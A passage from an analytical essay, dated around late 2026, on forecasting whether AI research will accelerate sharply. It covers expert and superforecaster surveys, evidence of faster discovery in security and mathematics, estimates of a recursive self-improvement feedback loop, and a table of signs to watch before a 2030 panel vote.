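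It therefore helps to ask people in advance how a result would change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes doing this for a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. After the respondents learned the results, their forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together. They also saw one another's forecasts, so the trial results may explain only part of this change.

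### What forecasters said would change their minds

In a small pilot survey published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast, and how various hypothetical test results would change their answers. Of the eight experts, one had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a field related to AI, and three more had done research in machine learning, so they were not typical AI scientists.

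The exact question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance at least as much as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which counts both computing power and improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

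| Hypothetical result | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats people on RE-Bench, whose research tasks last about a day | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some remained much more sceptical |

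METR concluded that success on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement, since the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. But nearly all of that change came from the superforecasters. By the odds rule, their answers imply that they thought such success was about two and a half times as likely if rapid acceleration was coming as if it was not. The experts' median barely moved, so they either expected the success anyway or did not consider it strong evidence of rapid acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that forecasters' estimates rose to 18%, which could suggest that both groups changed their minds.

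AI mastering RE-Bench would change the odds little, because many respondents already expected that by 2027. Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's initial training were the part of progress most likely to speed up, and that the supply of computing power was unlikely to accelerate sharply.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. They considered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed that progress became three or ten times as fast. The experts mostly thought a threefold acceleration would mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on that, and they doubted that AGI would cause such events, because they expected physical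 limits and human intervention to prevent them.

METR calls the results only suggestive. With 18 people, one or two changed answers could shift a median considerably, and some respondents appear to have understood the questions differently. Still, the pilot shows what result would persuade sceptics. On METR's tasks, a horizon of 35 hours would reach a working month in about nine months if it doubled every four months. On OpenAI's messier research tasks, the 50% horizon would not reach that length until about May 2029 at its recent pace. The later date is the better guide because the pilot's open-ended projects are more like OpenAI's tasks.

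### What LEAP's experts think is missing

In its eighth survey, conducted in April and May 2026, LEAP asked panelists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary mentions the question but does not list the factors they named. The closest published lists come from 2025, when LEAP asked about the weaknesses of AI systems and the barriers to adopting them.

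Murphy and colleagues grouped the weaknesses into seven kinds:

- inaccuracy, including made-up facts
- shallow reasoning
- lack of long-term memory
- limited ability to apply knowledge to new situations
- limited awareness of its own thinking, and limited continual learning
- weakness in robotics
- difficulty working with other AI systems

Most of these seven concern whether AI can carry out a long project without people. None is a shortage of chips or electricity, but panelists were asked about cognitive limits, so they didn't necessarily think supplies were ample.

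The list of barriers to adoption included regulation, poor data, lack of skills and difficulty fitting AI into existing organisations. LEAP excludes most such barriers from the rapid scenario, but not unreliability and cost, which also appear in its conditions for what AI must be able to do.

### Where discoveries have sped up

If AI can already do original work faster than people, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of pace in public records up to August and found the clearest one in software security. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in the first seven months of 2026, at least 18 of them found by AI. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly, so many of the new finds probably matter less.

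Mathematics had probably sped up too, though METR found this hard to measure. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since strengthened the case that mathematics has sped up.

METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of how algorithms have improved, including the playing strength of the chess program Stockfish and a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI made five of the contributions to that contest, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement.

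This result counts against a strong feedback loop, because AI research consists partly of finding better algorithms. Ease of checking cannot explain it, since anyone can check an algorithm's speed by timing the program. METR suggests that people may have spent much more on finding vulnerabilities, that AI may be worse at algorithms, or that AI companies may be keeping their discoveries secret. Secrecy is plausible because Anthropic limits how much the public version of its Fable 5 model helps with building leading AI systems, so outsiders cannot easily find out what the model could do without those limits.

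Science as a whole had changed less. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined papers posted online and found that their number had grown fastest in AI itself. Papers contained no more theorems, figures or tables than before, and the rate of errors in mathematical theorems had not fallen since 2022. Brand's analysis dates from June, before most of the year's best-known AI results, and a project that began with better AI in 2026 may not produce a paper until 2027.

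### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

AI companies and outside analysts agree that the effect of automating AI research is uncertain. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, finds evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but says much less is known about how far automation would accelerate AI. Leaders of AI companies signed a 2026 statement, which Clark reproduces, saying that they could be close to automating AI research and that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict.

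Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself, the point at which AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or computing. Using the general capability index that Epoch AI also studied, they roughly calculate that each extra point has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that the loop would need at least 15% per point to sustain itself.

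According to their other figures, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, the doubling makes research about 1.5 times as productive, but the loop requires productivity to nearly double.

So the loop was not self-sustaining in September 2026, though Cunningham and colleagues say it seems to be strengthening. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also warn that AI might become much better at AI research without improving as much at other valuable work.

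Companies could narrow the uncertainty without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computing they use in training, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing or both. The answers would be direct evidence on whether extra research labour can make up for scarce chips.

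We also lack good evidence on how much a better model helps research, which self-reports measure badly. On 30 November, METR described a pilot experiment that randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight working hours to speed up a program that further trains a finished model. Everyone got an AI, so METR avoided the problem of its earlier trials, in which many programmers refused to work without one. Repeating the experiment with each new model could show whether the 9% is rising towards 15%.

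One forecast of when AI would double the pace of research has already proved too cautious. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* forecast horizons of about six months in early 2028, and guessed that this would be enough to double the pace of research at AI companies. METR's estimate for Anthropic was already close to a doubling in autumn 2026, when horizons were closer to a working week. The two measures of pace are not identical, but AI seems to help research well before it can complete a long project alone.

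### Signs to watch

The table lists concrete signs and their status in early December 2026. The last column shows whether people on both sides have said in advance that they would accept the sign as evidence.

| Sign | Premise it tests | Status | Accepted by both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For the scenario** | | | |
| AI completes month-long projects very reliably, without steering | Task length and independence | Not yet. OpenAI reports 35% unaided success on research tasks of four to eight hours | Partly: in METR's pilot it persuaded superforecasters but left experts where they were |
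| AI succeeds where results are hard to check | Independence | Weak. METR's staff found none of the AI tests that models designed useful | No record of agreement |
| AI research measurably speeds up | Timing | Yes at Anthropic, by about 1.9 times according to METR; not yet self-sustaining by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate | Partly: Narayanan allows that AI improving itself could overturn his view |
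| Public records for better algorithms fall faster | Timing | No clear change by August, according to METR | No record of agreement |
| Laboratory results arrive faster | Bottlenecks | No clear sign. Murphy and colleagues cite an analysis in which AI-discovered drugs did no better than usual in phase II | No record of agreement |
| **Against the scenario** | | | |
| Time horizons flatten | Task length | No sign in METR's November update | No record of agreement |
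| Power or chips run short | Timing | Not yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in total chips of about 3.3 times a year | No record of agreement |

AI success on work that is hard to check would probably be the most informative sign now. After the proofs and software of 2026, further success on checkable problems is likely whether or not the scenario is coming. AI has a much poorer record at choosing research questions and judging unclear results, so a run of successes there would be more surprising. Even in ordinary programming, work that passes automatic tests may not be good enough to use. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed one benchmark's tests.

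These signs are also hard to interpret. After a year, horizons that doubled every four months would be about 2.4 times as long as horizons that doubled every seven. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is much wider than that, from 5 to 66 hours, so it might take results from several models to reveal a slowdown. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, would give most weight to Anthropic's index when looking for a feedback loop, because it probably contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's. But Anthropic also sells the models that its index measures.

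Sarma and colleagues suggest two results that should make governments reconsider forecasts of slow progress: AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and AI automating more than half of AI research. But they caution that if new ideas are getting harder to find, companies may need to automate more research just to keep progress at its current pace.

### What the vote in 2030 can settle

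The December 2030 vote will show how accurately LEAP's panelists predicted its result, but it may not resolve the dispute over whether AI can complete years of work in days. The scenarios also cover robots, writing and administration, so a majority for the moderate or rapid scenario would not show whether AI was finishing years of research in a week.

The panel's vote could also be split. If 23% voted for rapid progress, the average expert's forecast from 2025 would be exactly right, but the panel would still disagree about what had happened, and each side could say the other had misread the description.

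The panel's membership may change too. Murphy and colleagues say that a replacement panel would be 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% people from industry and 10% economists. In the first surveys, 22% of the experts were computer scientists and 20% were economists. This change may not matter much, since experts' fields made little difference to their forecasts. A bigger problem could be that panelists can judge only the AI they know about. If a company keeps its strongest research system to itself, most of them will be voting on weaker ones.

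In 2025, LEAP asked panelists to predict how many of their colleagues would consider each of the seven weaknesses serious at the end of 2030. If most panelists then reject the rapid scenario but no longer regard memory or continual learning as serious problems, a lack of independence is unlikely to be the main reason. Separate questions about research, robots and the other parts of the scenario would make the reason clearer. It would be best to write them before 2030, while nobody knows which answers will favour which side.
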